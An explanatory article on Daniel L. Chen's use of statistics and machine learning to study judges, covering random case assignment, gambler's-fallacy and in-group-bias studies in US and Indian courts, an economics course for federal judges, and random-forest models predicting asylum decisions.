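# Daniel L. Chen's research on machine learning and judicial decisions

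## Chen's aims, his data and his path from Zurich to Toulouse

Daniel L. Chen is an economist and lawyer who applies statistics and machine learning to court records to predict, explain or audit judges' decisions. He calls this work judicial analytics. He is a professor at the Toulouse School of Economics and a director of research at the CNRS, the French national research agency. He and his co-authors have turned court records from the United States, India and other countries into data that researchers can use to test what influences judges' decisions.

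In *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, Chen (2018) proposes using these methods to expose extra-legal factors, meaning anything that affects a ruling but should not, such as the time of day. He also wants to use them to find where similar cases end differently because different judges heard them, and to measure how rulings affect society, which judges have mostly had to guess. He does not argue there for replacing judges. He says a machine trained on their past decisions would inherit their faults.

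Chen also aims for reform, partly through teaching. A law journal post, *Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to a More Equitable Judiciary*, quotes his wish to "educate legal decision makers in the tools of data analysis". He cites a study of NBA referees, whose racial bias fell once they were aware of it.

### Random assignment and prediction

Much of this research depends on the random assignment of cases to judges. Many courts assign cases by lot or by rota, so neither the parties nor the judges choose who hears what, and different judges' cases are comparable on average. Suppose two judges in the same courthouse each hear a thousand asylum claims, and one grants 600 while the other grants 200. The first judge might have received stronger claims if the cases weren't randomly assigned. Random assignment gives both judges roughly equal numbers of strong claims, so a gap that large has to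 come from the judges. The comparison holds only within the pool of cases that the court distributes this way, and it becomes less reliable as the number of cases shrinks.

To predict decisions from past cases, a researcher takes a large set of closed cases, each with a known outcome and some recorded features, such as the applicant's nationality, the date and the judge. A program searches one part of the set for the combination of features that best separates grants from denials. The researcher then applies the resulting rule to the remaining cases and counts how often it is right. US asylum judges grant about 35% of applications, so the rule's accuracy must be compared with the roughly 65% that could be achieved by predicting denial every time.

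A model can predict rulings well without explaining them. For example, an applicant's nationality may help predict asylum rulings because judges are prejudiced, or because people from a country at war have stronger claims. Random assignment of cases to judges helps with part of this problem, because it separates the judge's influence from that of the case.

### Equal treatment in words and symbols

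To say what counts as bias, Chen needs a definition of its absence. He starts from justice as equal treatment before the law, joined to "equality based on recognition of difference", and sorts what one might know about a case into two lists. X holds the features that may properly shape the outcome, such as what the defendant did. W holds the features that should not. In his slides for a lecture at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, Chen, in *Can AI Help Courts be Fair and Just?*, puts race, gender, name, football, the weather, the judge's lunchtime and the preceding case in W. The definition then has three lines:

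Y = f(X) + ε

Y ⟂ W

var(ε) ⟂ W

Y is the ruling, f is the rule that maps the relevant features to a ruling, and ε is the part of the ruling that those features don't explain. The sign ⟂ means "is statistically independent of". So irrelevant features should change neither the outcome nor the variance of ε, which means that rulings should be as easy to predict for one kind of person as for another.

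The condition on variance is less familiar, and an invented case shows why it matters. Half the applicants in each of two ethnic groups have strong claims. The judge reads the first group's files carefully, grants every strong claim and refuses every weak one, but decides the second group's claims by tossing a coin. Both groups win half the time, so comparing grant rates would not reveal the problem. However, the facts predict the rulings perfectly in the first group and not at all in the second.

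Chen bases the two lists on the control principle from philosophy, the idea that we may judge people only for what they control. In his notation, a person's actions, a, lead to X but not to W (a → X, a ↛ W).

Read literally, the definition's condition Y ⟂ W is too strong. If one group has better claims than another, a flawless judge will grant more of them, and outcomes will differ by group. Chen's prose makes clear that he is comparing people who are otherwise alike, so the condition has to hold X fixed. The control principle is a harder problem. An asylum seeker doesn't choose to come from a country at war, but the war bears directly on the claim. Chen partly concedes this, allowing that during a violent conflict the country and the date might rightly settle a case. Someone must still make a legal and moral judgment, which no dataset can supply, about which list each feature belongs in.

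Given these lists, the best predictor of past rulings is not a model of good law. If judges have for decades given longer sentences to defendants with certain names, a program built to match the record will be more accurate when it uses those names, because it reproduces the prejudice. A program without the names will be less accurate but closer to the law. Deleting W only partly solves the problem, since a permitted feature such as an address can stand in for a forbidden one such as race. Chen adds that a single landmark case can overturn decades of decisions, and a model fitted to those decisions would keep predicting the old law.

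The same notation covers differences between judges. If each judge j has a separate rule, f<sub>j</sub>(X), identical cases can end differently depending on which judge is randomly assigned. If the unexplained part, ε<sub>j</sub>, also varies by judge, some judges are harder to predict than others. Chen connects this difference in predictability with judicial indifference, his term for a judge's weak preference between outcomes on the legal merits.

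### Measuring what rulings do

Chen takes the phrase "great transformation" in his article's title from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. He argues that American law came to rely on reasoning about consequences and efficiency over the last century, and that the next step is to measure the consequences. His example is *Kelo v. City of New London*, the 2005 case in which the US Supreme Court let a city take private land for economic development. According to Chen, the justices were speculating when they debated whether such takings help growth or rob the poor.

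Judges cannot decide cases at random for the sake of an experiment. But the federal appeals courts, known as circuit courts, draw panels of three from pools of 8 to 40 judges, and a judge's background helps to predict the judge's vote. In some years chance gives a circuit more Democratic appointees in land cases, say, than its pool would lead one to expect. Its precedents then tilt for a reason that has nothing to do with the local economy. Chen describes this as a "retrospective clinical trial" and estimates its results in two steps, which in simplified form are:

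Law<sub>ct</sub> = γ<sub>0</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>Z<sub>ct</sub> + controls + η<sub>ct</sub>

Y<sub>ict</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>Law<sub>ct</sub> + controls + ε<sub>ict</sub>

Here Law is the direction of the rulings in circuit c and year t, such as the share that favour plaintiffs. Z describes the judges randomly assigned to the panels, and Y is now an outcome, such as income, for person or county i. The first equation isolates the part of Law that comes from random assignment. The second estimates the effect of that part on Y, which is β<sub>1</sub>. The controls include the make-up of the pool of judges, because only the draw from the pool is random. The pool itself depends on presidents' appointments, which follow the politics of their time.

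With this method, Chen and his co-authors found that after a pro-choice appellate ruling, states were 18% less likely to have each of several abortion restrictions, such as compulsory waiting periods. Chen warns that some of the effect is probably mechanical, since the ruling may concern the same regulation that the researchers count. Another study found that rulings for the government's power to take land raised both growth and inequality. The method also assumes that a panel affects society only through the direction of its rulings, but panels also write reasons and set remedies, which a tally of wins and losses leaves out.

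Chen himself points out an awkward fact about his work. The influences he would like to remove from judging are also useful to him, because he can measure the effects of a ruling when it depends partly on chance.

### From Zurich to Toulouse

Chen worked in development economics before he turned to courts. According to his *Research and Teaching Statement* (Chen, 2023), he finished a doctorate at MIT in 2004 under Esther Duflo, a pioneer of experiments in economic policy, with research on the economics of religious fundamentalism. He earned a law degree from Harvard in 2009 and taught at Duke University. In 2012 he received tenure at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal university, where he co-founded the Center for Law and Economics. Several studies behind his later programme first appeared as ETH working papers, including those on land seizure, free speech and abortion rulings, all dated 2014.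 He moved to Toulouse in 2015, and the CNRS appointed him director of research in 2018.

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, paid for much of this work through a grant that spanned Chen's move from Zurich to Toulouse. The grant ran from 1 September 2014 to 31 August 2019 and supported his project on the "origins and effects of normative commitments", which are people's views of the right thing to do. Chen asked whether people obey the law because of its incentives or its legitimacy. According to the summary in Toulouse School of Economics' *NormCommitt*, he planned to study drug companies' payments to doctors in health care, and to use random assignment in courts to trace the effects of precedent in 24 areas of law.

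Machine learning is absent from that plan but prominent in the final report, CORDIS's *Origins and Effects of Normative Commitments*, where the aim is to use predictions to detect when judges are most likely to let extra-legal biases affect their decisions. The report lists two main products: 12 terabytes of data on judges and courts, and oTree, free software for running social science experiments, which researchers now use in more than 23 countries.

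### The court records

The number of cases is a better guide to the size of Chen's data than the twelve terabytes he often cites, because recorded speech takes up far more room than text. The sizes below come from his 2018 article and his 2023 statement.

| Records | Size | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| US circuit courts | 380,000 cases and a million judges' votes, from 1891 | Full text, 5 million citation links, biographies of 268 judges |
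| US immigration courts | 1 million asylum decisions, 15 million hearing sessions | Judge, court, time of day, outcome |
| US district courts | At least 1 million criminal sentences, from 1992 | Sentence and the judge's identity |
| New Orleans prosecutors | About half a million defendants over a decade | The path from arrest to any final sentence |
| US Supreme Court | 2,500 hours of oral argument, from 1955 | Speech, with lawyers' biographies and ratings of their voices |
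| Indian courts | 8.7 million case records, 67 million hearings | Records from 24 High Courts and 3,000 lower courts |

The reported counts vary somewhat. Chen put the circuit court collection at roughly half a million cases in 2023, and the 2018 article mentions "millions" of district court sentences, while the later statement gives one million. The level of detail also varies. Chen links the full circuit court collection to a 5% random sample in which other scholars coded more than 400 features by hand, including whether each vote was liberal or conservative. He also links it to a separate set of 6,000 cases, from 25 areas of law, with hand-coded meanings. For the rest, he has the text, votes and citations, and must infer the meaning. The New Orleans records are unusual because they include people whom prosecutors sent home without a trial and who therefore never appear in court files.

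He is building similar collections for Kenya, Chile, Peru and Indonesia.

### Elliott Ash and other collaborators

Chen's most important co-author on the text-based work is Elliott Ash, an associate professor of law, economics and data science at ETH Zurich's Center for Law and Economics, which Chen helped to found. Like Chen, Ash holds a doctorate in economics and a law degree, in his case from Columbia. He came to Zurich by way of Princeton and Warwick, according to the biography published with *Courts of Tomorrow* (Ash, 2025), a talk on AI tools for Pakistani judges. Chen's personal website, *Daniel L. Chen*, lists ten selected publications, including three with Ash: one also with Suresh Naidu on economics training for American judges, one also with Arianna Ornaghi on judges' attitudes to gender, and one with a larger team on in-group bias in India, meaning more favourable treatment of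 people who share the judge's identity.

Chen's other co-authors vary by subject. Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue worked with him on how a judge's previous decision affects the next one, and Sultan Mehmood and Avner Seror worked with him on judges who fast during Ramadan. Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Christian Hansen helped him develop statistical methods for choosing among many judicial characteristics when estimating the effects of rulings. Susan Yeh co-wrote several of the precedent studies. Manuel Ramos-Maqueda has worked with him on much of the court reform research, and Sandeep Bhupatiraju and Shareen Joshi on much of the research on Indian courts. The physician and anthropologist Eric Reinhart writes with him on jails and on race in American sentencing.

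### DE JURE, AMICUS and *Machine Justice*

In 2019 Chen became lead investigator of DE JURE (Data and Evidence for Justice Reform), a World Bank programme, and his work moved from old records towards experiments in working courts. In some countries the team works with judiciaries and their training academies to design and test changes, and often writes the software. Elsewhere it works with other bodies that help people reach the courts, or obtains records and looks for delays and inconsistencies that might prompt reform. Chen says his justice research has included randomised trials in 17 countries.

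A newer name is AMICUS, short for Analytical Metrics for Informed Courtroom Understanding and Strategy. A profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center presents it as a team of computer scientists, economists and lawyers led by Chen. It is also the title of a €14 million proposal for an ERC Synergy grant, which funds small groups of leading researchers. Chen's website describes the proposal as "recommended for funding in 2024", but no published list confirms that the ERC has funded it. AMICUS is not among the 57 projects that the ERC (2024) selected that year or the 66 that the ERC (2025) selected a year later. For 2026, CNRS's *ERC Synergy 2026* lists nine winning projects with researchers from the CNRS or its joint laboratories, and Chen is not on the list. The website and the lists could both be right, because a review panel can find a proposal worth funding and still run out of money before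 reaching it.

Chen has spent the past few years largely on American fellowships. He was at the American Bar Foundation from July 2023 to August 2024, working with Reinhart on race and American judges, then at the Radcliffe Institute in 2024–25 and at Stanford's Hoover Institution in 2025–26. For 2026–27 he is at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), writing a book, *Machine Justice*. According to CASBS's *Daniel Chen*, the book draws on his studies of how timing, context and mental load sway judges, and in it he asks how AI tools might reduce those effects without undermining the courts' legitimacy. Chen treats the safety of such tools as a question about institutions and the rule of law as well as a technical one.

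## What randomly assigned cases show about judges' biases

### The gambler's fallacy in asylum courts

After a fair coin lands heads three times, people tend to expect tails next, although the odds haven't changed. Psychologists call this the gambler's fallacy. A judge who made this mistake would expect a weak asylum claim after granting a strong one, and might refuse the next applicant on evidence that would otherwise have been enough. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue looked for this pattern in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, a 2016 working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published later that year. They studied 150,357 decisions by 357 US immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. The judges granted asylum in 29% of these cases.

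Random assignment alone isn't enough for this test, because the order of the cases matters too. Each judge generally takes cases in the order they joined the queue, and so can't place a weak claim after a strong one. A war may still send many strong claims to a court at once, but that would make neighbouring rulings more alike, and the researchers were looking for the opposite. They estimated:

Y<sub>it</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>i,t−1</sub> + controls + ε<sub>it</sub>

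Y<sub>it</sub> is 1 if judge i grants asylum in case t and 0 otherwise, so β<sub>1</sub> is the change in the chance of a grant when the same judge granted the previous claim. The controls include recent grants by the judge and by other judges in the same court, the applicant's nationality and the time of day. If only the merits mattered, β<sub>1</sub> would be zero.

The drop was 0.5 percentage points in the full sample. It grew to 1.1 points when the researchers left out judges who nearly always approve or nearly always refuse applicants of a given kind. It reached 3.3 points when the two cases also fell on the same day and had started in the same way, either with the applicant coming forward or with the government catching the applicant. The larger drop among the remaining judges fits Chen's idea of judicial indifference, since a judge with no strong leaning is easier to sway. The effect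 was also larger among judges with less than eight years' experience.

Judges' last two decisions help to separate the gambler's fallacy from other explanations. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after two grants than after two denials. They were 3.7 points less likely to do so after a denial and then a grant than after two denials, but a grant and then a denial made no clear difference. This is evidence against private quotas, because a judge with a quota would respond to the number of recent grants regardless of their order. However, Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak after a strong one.

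The asylum data also don't show which decisions were correct, so the researchers turned to decisions they could check. They studied loan officers in an Indian experiment, who reviewed old applications in random order, and baseball umpires, whose calls they could compare with the measured path of the ball. Both groups showed the same pattern. Among loan officers with moderate approval rates, approving one loan cut the chance of approving the next by 23 percentage points when pay didn't depend on accuracy, but by only 5 points when it did.

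The asylum effect changes few rulings. The researchers estimate the share as −2β<sub>1</sub>a(1 − a), where a is the overall grant rate. This gives 1.6% of decisions in the group with the 3.3-point effect and about 0.2% in the full sample, or some 300 of 150,000 rulings.

The estimate also does not identify the affected rulings. If 1,000 applicants in the most affected group each appeared straight after a successful applicant, about 33 more of them would lose than if the previous applicants had lost. The data do not show which of the losing applicants those 33 are, so an applicant could not use the study to prove that a particular refusal was biased.

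### Elections, football and hungry judges

American appeals judges also seem to respond to the political calendar. Chen reports that panels are 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to have a dissent in the quarter before a presidential election than in the quarter after it. The average dissent rate is 8%. Judges' votes also follow the party of the president who appointed them more closely before an election. He attributes this to campaigns reminding judges of their partisan identities, because the pattern follows the date the court publishes its decision and not earlier dates in the case.

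Chen and his co-authors have also found that US judges take days, but not months, off a sentence on the defendant's birthday. They found that sentences in New Orleans are 8% longer when the judge and defendant share a first initial, and that asylum judges' grant rate is 3.7 percentage points higher the day after a professional football win than the day after a loss.

Any of these effects could be real, but a researcher who looks for enough of them will find some by luck. Economists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Chen's 2018 article has a table with 15 entries for influences on judges, across five sets of records. If none of 15 independent influences had any effect, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one would appear significant. The true number of tests is probably higher than 15, because a researcher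 can try each influence on different courts, dates and groups of defendants.

A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.3%. The gambler's fallacy result passes, since on the figures in Chen's article chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. The football result fails, since chance would produce it about 0.8% of the time. Chen adds that the football effect comes entirely from applicants without lawyers, but the difference between the two groups is significant only at the looser 10% level.

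Chen cites two well-known studies by other researchers that have since been challenged. In one of them, published in 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges approved about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by its end, and about 65% again after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random, since prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team replied that the pattern held after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Andreas Glöckner then used simulations to show that some of the drop could occur because favourable rulings take longer and judges avoid starting long cases just before a break. In Chen's own asylum data, judges are more lenient before lunch and towards the end of the day, which is hard to reconcile with a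 simple explanation based on hunger.

The other study, by Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian, found that US immigration judges grant fewer applications on hotter days. Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, corrected errors in the data, extended the period it covered and found no reliable effect of temperature. Chen has also reported a temperature effect in these courts, and his result needs to be checked in the same way.

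### In-group bias in Indian criminal courts

The largest of these studies, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2025), found almost no bias among judges towards defendants who share their gender, religion or surname. Chen and his colleagues used more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. The working paper (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) gives the design and estimates in detail.

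Indian court records don't state anyone's gender or religion, so the team trained a neural network to infer them from names. The training data were 13.7 million names from Delhi's voter rolls, labelled by gender, and 1.4 million from a railway exam, labelled by religion. The network processes the letters in both directions, so it can distinguish Khan, a distinctly Muslim surname, from Khanna, which is not. When a person checked a sample of names from the court records, the network was right 97% of the time.

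Few of these courts use a lottery. Instead, fixed rules send each type of charge from each police station to a particular courtroom, and judges rotate between courtrooms. Long delays make it hard to foresee who will be sitting when a case is first heard. The team confirmed that women were no more likely than men to come before a female judge, and that Muslims were no more likely than others to come before a Muslim judge. For gender, the main equation was:

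Y<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>MaleJudge<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>MaleDefendant<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(MaleJudge<sub>i</sub> × MaleDefendant<sub>i</sub>) + controls + ε<sub>i</sub>

Y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the defendant is acquitted. Having a male judge rather than a female one changes a woman's chance of acquittal by β<sub>1</sub> and a man's by β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>, so β<sub>3</sub> measures in-group bias. Male judges' acquittal rate was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower than female judges', but the gap was about the same for male and female defendants.

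| Match between judge and defendant | Change in chance of acquittal (percentage points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Same gender, all cases | 0.0 to 0.2 | No |
| Same religion, all cases | −0.1 to 0.2 | No |
| Same surname, all cases | −0.1 to 0.0 | No |
| Same gender, extra effect if the victim's gender differs from the defendant's | −0.6 | No |
| Same religion, extra effect if the victim's religion differs from the defendant's | 0.7 | No |
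| Same gender, extra effect in crimes against women | −0.9 | No |
| Same religion, extra effect during Ramadan | 1.9 | Only at the 10% level |
| Same surname, extra effect if the name is rare | 3.2 to 3.3 | Yes |

The estimates in the first two rows are close to zero and unusually precise. Their 95% confidence intervals rule out a gender or religious bias above 0.6 points, whereas similar studies elsewhere have typically found 5 to 20 points. Sharing a gender or religion with the judge didn't speed up the case either.

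The surname test is a rough substitute for a test of caste bias. Common surnames such as Kumar and Singh reveal little about caste, while a rare one often indicates a small community. But a judge and a defendant with the same rare surname could also be relatives, and few defendants have a judge who shares their rare surname. *Caste Aside?* (Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of the Patna High Court, found no evidence of name-based "matching" between litigants and judges, but most people in those records had surnames that don't indicate caste.

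The Ramadan estimate is weaker. It was the only one of the four tests of gender or religion in sensitive settings that came close to statistical significance, and the abstract of the 2025 article omits it. An earlier study by Mehmood, Seror and Chen found much larger effects of Ramadan on acquittals in Pakistan and India, but it measured leniency towards all defendants, not favouritism towards those of the judge's own religion.

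An estimate of zero in-group bias doesn't show that Indian courts treat everyone equally. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges were equally harsh on Muslims, β<sub>3</sub> would still be zero. The study also leaves out bail and cannot detect bias in whom the police arrest. Only 27% of the outcomes were clearly good or bad for the defendant, although the results held when the team dropped the rest. An average may also hide judges whose biases run in opposite directions. Yoresh and Zou (2026) conclude in *The lifecycle of judicial bias* that judicial bias is neither innate nor inevitable and that experiences and relationships shape it.

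The Indian team also examined why its result was so unusual. It collected nine earlier studies of in-group bias among judges and juries and found that many had results just large enough to be statistically significant. By its estimate, a study that found a small, insignificant bias was only 3% as likely to be published as one that found a significant bias. Correcting for the unpublished studies cut the average effect from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.046. Nine studies from different countries are limited evidence for such a correction, and bias may really be stronger in some of those places. Still, more than one researcher told the team about abandoning a project on in-group bias after finding no effect.

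### Economics lessons for federal judges

Judges also change with what they learn. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive two-week course that trained almost half of US federal judges between 1976 and 1999. Its backers included conservative foundations and large companies. Judges heard economists from Milton Friedman on the right to Paul Samuelson on the left, but a regular instructor recalled that the liberal economists got the politically harmless topics (quoted in a manuscript of the article, Ash, Chen and Naidu 2024).

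Courts assigned cases to these judges at random, but nobody assigned judges to the course. The researchers relied on its admission rule instead. Places went to the first applicants, and demand exceeded supply until the late 1980s, so the year in which a judge attended was partly luck. They left out judges who never attended, who differed from the others beforehand, and compared each attender with colleagues who went at other times:

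Y<sub>ijct</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> + α<sub>ct</sub> + γPost<sub>jt</sub> + controls + ε<sub>ijct</sub>

Here Y is the outcome of case i. The term α<sub>j</sub> captures the constant habits of judge j, and α<sub>ct</sub> captures whatever affected all judges in court c in year t. Post is 1 in the years after judge j took the course, so γ is the change associated with attending.

The team first examined judges' language. It used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists, to measure how close the language in about 200,000 appeals cases from 1970 to 2005 was to terms such as "externality" and "deterrence". In the first few years after the course, judges' opinions moved about 0.3 standard deviations closer to this vocabulary, but the effect later faded. Judges did not use more statistical language, so they seem to have picked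 up economic concepts more than quantitative methods.

Judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency, which economists of this school had often criticised. However, votes were already shifting in the three years before attendance, and judges who were turning against regulation may have enrolled for that reason. The earlier shift disappears in some versions of the analysis while the effect remains, but Ash and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out this explanation. The effect disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each case rather than to each judge in each year.

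The team had data on about a million criminal sentences from the district courts. After judges took the course, the share of defendants they sent to prison rose by about 6 percentage points. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but for drug offences it was 4 points and not clearly different from zero. The team links this difference to instructors such as Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs. Sentences also became about 20% longer, though that estimate depends more on the choice of method.

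The course may not belong on Chen's list of factors that should not affect a ruling, because the study doesn't show whether judges who have learned to weigh costs decide better or worse than before. The results do count against the theories that judges only apply the written law or only follow their party. If either were true, a two-week economics course would not have changed their rulings.

These findings depend on judges in the same court and year hearing comparable cases. In 2015 Adam Chilton and Marin Levy compared actual appeals panels with computer-generated random panels and found evidence that some courts' panels were not random. Ash and colleagues reply that their main results hold when they drop those courts. That answers the objection for this study, but not for Chen's other work on appeals courts.

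### From judges' habits to the effects of rulings

Chen's two-step method for measuring the effects of rulings also depends on the random assignment of judges to cases. His work on abortion law shows why the first step, predicting rulings from the judges' traits, is necessary. A circuit whose states are becoming more liberal may have both pro-choice rulings and fewer restrictions on abortion, even if the rulings have no effect.

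Suppose Democratic presidents appointed half of a circuit's judges, and the circuit hears four abortion appeals in a year. The four panels have 12 seats, so Democratic appointees should fill six on average. If random assignment gives them nine, the surplus of three is due to chance. If Democratic appointees vote for abortion rights more often, the surplus predicts extra pro-choice rulings that are unrelated to public opinion in the circuit's states. The second step compares state laws after a surplus of Democratic appointees with state laws after a shortfall.

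The laws in Chen's index were compulsory waiting periods, bans on public funding and rules requiring parental notification. The likelihood of each restriction fell by 18% within a year of a pro-choice ruling. Chen found no change in state laws in the years before the rulings, which is evidence against the idea that courts and legislatures were both following public opinion.

A judge's party is only one of many traits that might predict a ruling. Others include religion, race and education, and the combinations run into the hundreds. With few cases and many traits, an ordinary regression will fit the rulings almost perfectly by accident. The "predicted" rulings then simply copy the real ones, along with everything that made them unsuitable for the purpose. Belloni, Chen, Chernozhukov and Hansen addressed this problem in a 2012 article in *Econometrica*, using cases on the government's power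 to take land. Their method chooses the traits with Lasso, a form of regression that minimises:

Σ(Law − Zγ)² + λΣ|γ<sub>k</sub>|

The first term penalises bad predictions of the law from the judges' traits, Z. The second penalises every trait the model uses, and a large enough λ makes most of the coefficients γ<sub>k</sub> exactly zero. The researcher then runs the usual two steps with the remaining traits. The method works if a few traits carry most of the predictive power. It also limits the temptation to try one trait after another until the desired effect appears.

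Chen suggests that anomalies such as the gambler's fallacy could also serve as predictors, but most are probably too weak. A factor that moves the grant rate by half a percentage point barely helps predict a ruling, and estimates based on it are unreliable. Elections affect judges more strongly, but they also change society directly, so a researcher could not attribute later changes to the rulings alone.

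Chilton and Levy's objection is more serious for this method than for the study of economics training, because the evidence here comes from the surplus of judges on a panel. If court staff arrange panels around judges' schedules, the surplus isn't purely random, but this would bias the results only if whatever shaped the panels also affected the outcome under study. Chen offers one relevant check from cases on the separation of church and state. The number of Jewish appointees who sat on the panels predicts rulings in favour of separation, while the number expected from the pool of available judges does not.

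## What models of case records and written opinions show

The natural experiments test one influence on judges at a time, whereas a predictive model uses the whole case record. The model's accuracy indicates how much of a ruling that record can account for. Chen helped build two models of US asylum decisions in 2017, and has since used them to argue that some judges make up their minds too early and that others have no strong reason to rule either way.

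### Predicting asylum decisions

*Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?* (Chen and Eagel, 2017) used 492,903 decisions that 441 judges made between 1981 and 2013. Chen and Eagel compiled 137 features for each case, including the applicant's nationality, the judge's law school, the weather, the amount of news about refugees and the judge's other rulings.

Chen and Eagel used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into small groups of similar ones through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has a lawyer, and predicts the most common outcome in each group. Because a single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in the data, they built 1,000, using a different random sample of cases for each tree and limiting each question to a random handful of features. For every year from 1986 to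 2013, they trained the forest on cases up to the end of the previous year and then predicted that year's rulings. By 2013 the model was right 82% of the time.

Always guessing "denied" would be right about 75% of the time in these records. By the paper's own count of hits and misses, the model was right 78% of the time across all years. The three-point gain understates the model's usefulness, because the model identified 76% of the successful applicants and the constant guess would identify none. But judges refused 45% of the applicants it predicted would succeed.

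Some of the features, such as a judge's average grant rate, also included rulings made after the one the model was predicting. When Chen and Eagel removed these features, accuracy averaged 79%. The past record of the judge and the court fell from 49% of the model's total weight to 27%, while nationality rose from about 2% to 10%. Chen wrote in a 2018 article that the predictions come mainly from trends in these past records and from the judge's characteristics, which might seem unfair. Together, those two groups of features carried 60% of the weight in the first version and 47% in the corrected one.

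Chen and Eagel attribute about 40% of the model's errors to Congolese applicants in one court, apparently New York, around the time of the Second Congo War. That share is hard to believe. The model made about 108,000 errors, so 40% would be about 43,000 Congolese cases. But Congo isn't among the five most common nationalities in the other 2017 study, and the fifth, Colombia, has fewer than 28,000 cases. Either the 40% refers only to errors from a few years or the nationality code is wrong.

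In that other study, *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, including Chen, tested how well a model can predict a decision on the day a case opens. Their 602,500 records had a grant rate of 35%. They trained random forests on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest, adding features step by step. The table gives the results as rounded in Chen's 2018 article. The last column is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen successful claim above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

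| Information used | Accuracy | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "denied") | 65% | 0.50 |
| Judge | 71% | 0.74 |
| Judge and opening date | 73% | 0.77 |
| Judge and nationality | 76% | 0.82 |
| Judge, nationality and opening date | 78% | 0.84 |
| Full model | 82% | 0.88 |

The judge's identity alone predicted decisions about as well as the applicant's nationality and language together, which gave 70% accuracy. The paper's abstract gives 80% accuracy for the judge and nationality, but the results give 76%. Unlike Chen and Eagel, the team didn't hold back the latest years for testing, so a forecast of next year's rulings would probably be less accurate.

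The last row of the table is ambiguous. Chen's article labels it "at case completion", which would mean that everything recorded during the case adds only four percentage points to the model's first-day accuracy. But Dunn and colleagues describe the full model as using features available when the case opens. If they are right, the increase from 78% to 82% does not measure what hearings add.

### Early predictability and snap judgments

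Chen calls this early predictability, meaning how well a ruling can be predicted before any hearing, and he sees it as a possible sign of snap judgments. But much of the 78% accuracy reflects the high denial rate, since always guessing "denied" would be right 65% of the time.

A judge's grant rate alone can account for nearly all of that judge's predictability. If a judge refuses 95 of 100 claims, someone who knows nothing about the applicants can guess refusal every time and be right 95% of the time, so a model can add at most five percentage points. If a judge grants half of all claims, guessing the same outcome every time is right only 50% of the time. Ranking judges by predictability therefore largely ranks them by how one-sided their rulings are, and Dunn and colleagues accept that some of the pattern they found "may be mechanical".

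A 95% refusal rate could come from glancing at each file or from holding full hearings and applying a very strict standard. Random assignment can show that a judge is stricter than colleagues in the same courthouse, but not that the judge is hastier. Comparisons between courthouses are weaker still. TRAC, a research centre that publishes immigration court data, points out that denial rates also depend on the types of cases a judge receives and whether the applicants are in detention.

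Nationality can also make rulings predictable. In Dunn and colleagues' data, judges granted 53% of Chinese asylum claims but fewer than 9% of Salvadoran ones, so predicting denial for every Salvadoran would be right 91% of the time. Prejudice may explain some of the gap, but many Salvadorans may also be fleeing dangers that fall outside the legal test, which requires persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion.

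The better evidence for snap judgments is that some judges are more predictable than others with similar grant rates. Courts assign cases at random, so differences between their applicants are unlikely to be the reason. Dunn and colleagues also found that highly predictable judges tend to hold fewer hearing sessions before they rule, although they don't report the size of the difference.

Chen's 2018 article complicates this finding because it reports that judges with higher grant rates hold more sessions. The predictable judges who hold few sessions are therefore mainly those who refuse nearly everyone. Chen suggests that generous judges may be collecting information to justify their decisions. A grant may also simply take more sessions than a refusal, in which case a short hearing record would result from strictness rather than haste. A court administrator has good reason to look at how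 particular judges run their hearings, but the evidence doesn't establish that they prejudge cases.

### Judicial indifference and missing facts

In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law* (2018), Chen also proposes that a model's failure to predict rulings may be a warning sign of judicial indifference, because a ruling is hard to predict when the facts don't push the judge strongly towards either outcome.

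It seems odd to worry both when judges are predictable and when they aren't. The two concerns are consistent if they apply to different moments in a case. Take three invented judges who each grant half of their claims:

| Judge | Accuracy when the case opens | Accuracy when it closes | Chen's likely concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | The hearing made no difference |
| B | 52% | 55% | The facts made no difference |
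| C | 55% | 90% | None |

Judge C decides on the evidence, so the rulings are hard to predict at first and easy to predict once the evidence is in. But a model can identify Judge C only if the court's records contain that evidence. The asylum records cover details such as nationality, family size and legal representation, but not whether the applicant's story was consistent or whether a doctor confirmed the marks of torture. A conscientious judge who decides on those grounds would therefore look just like Judge B.

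Dunn and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that courts should record more. Their finding that less predictable judges hold more hearing sessions also counts against reading low predictability as indifference, because a judge who didn't care which side won would have little reason to hold more.

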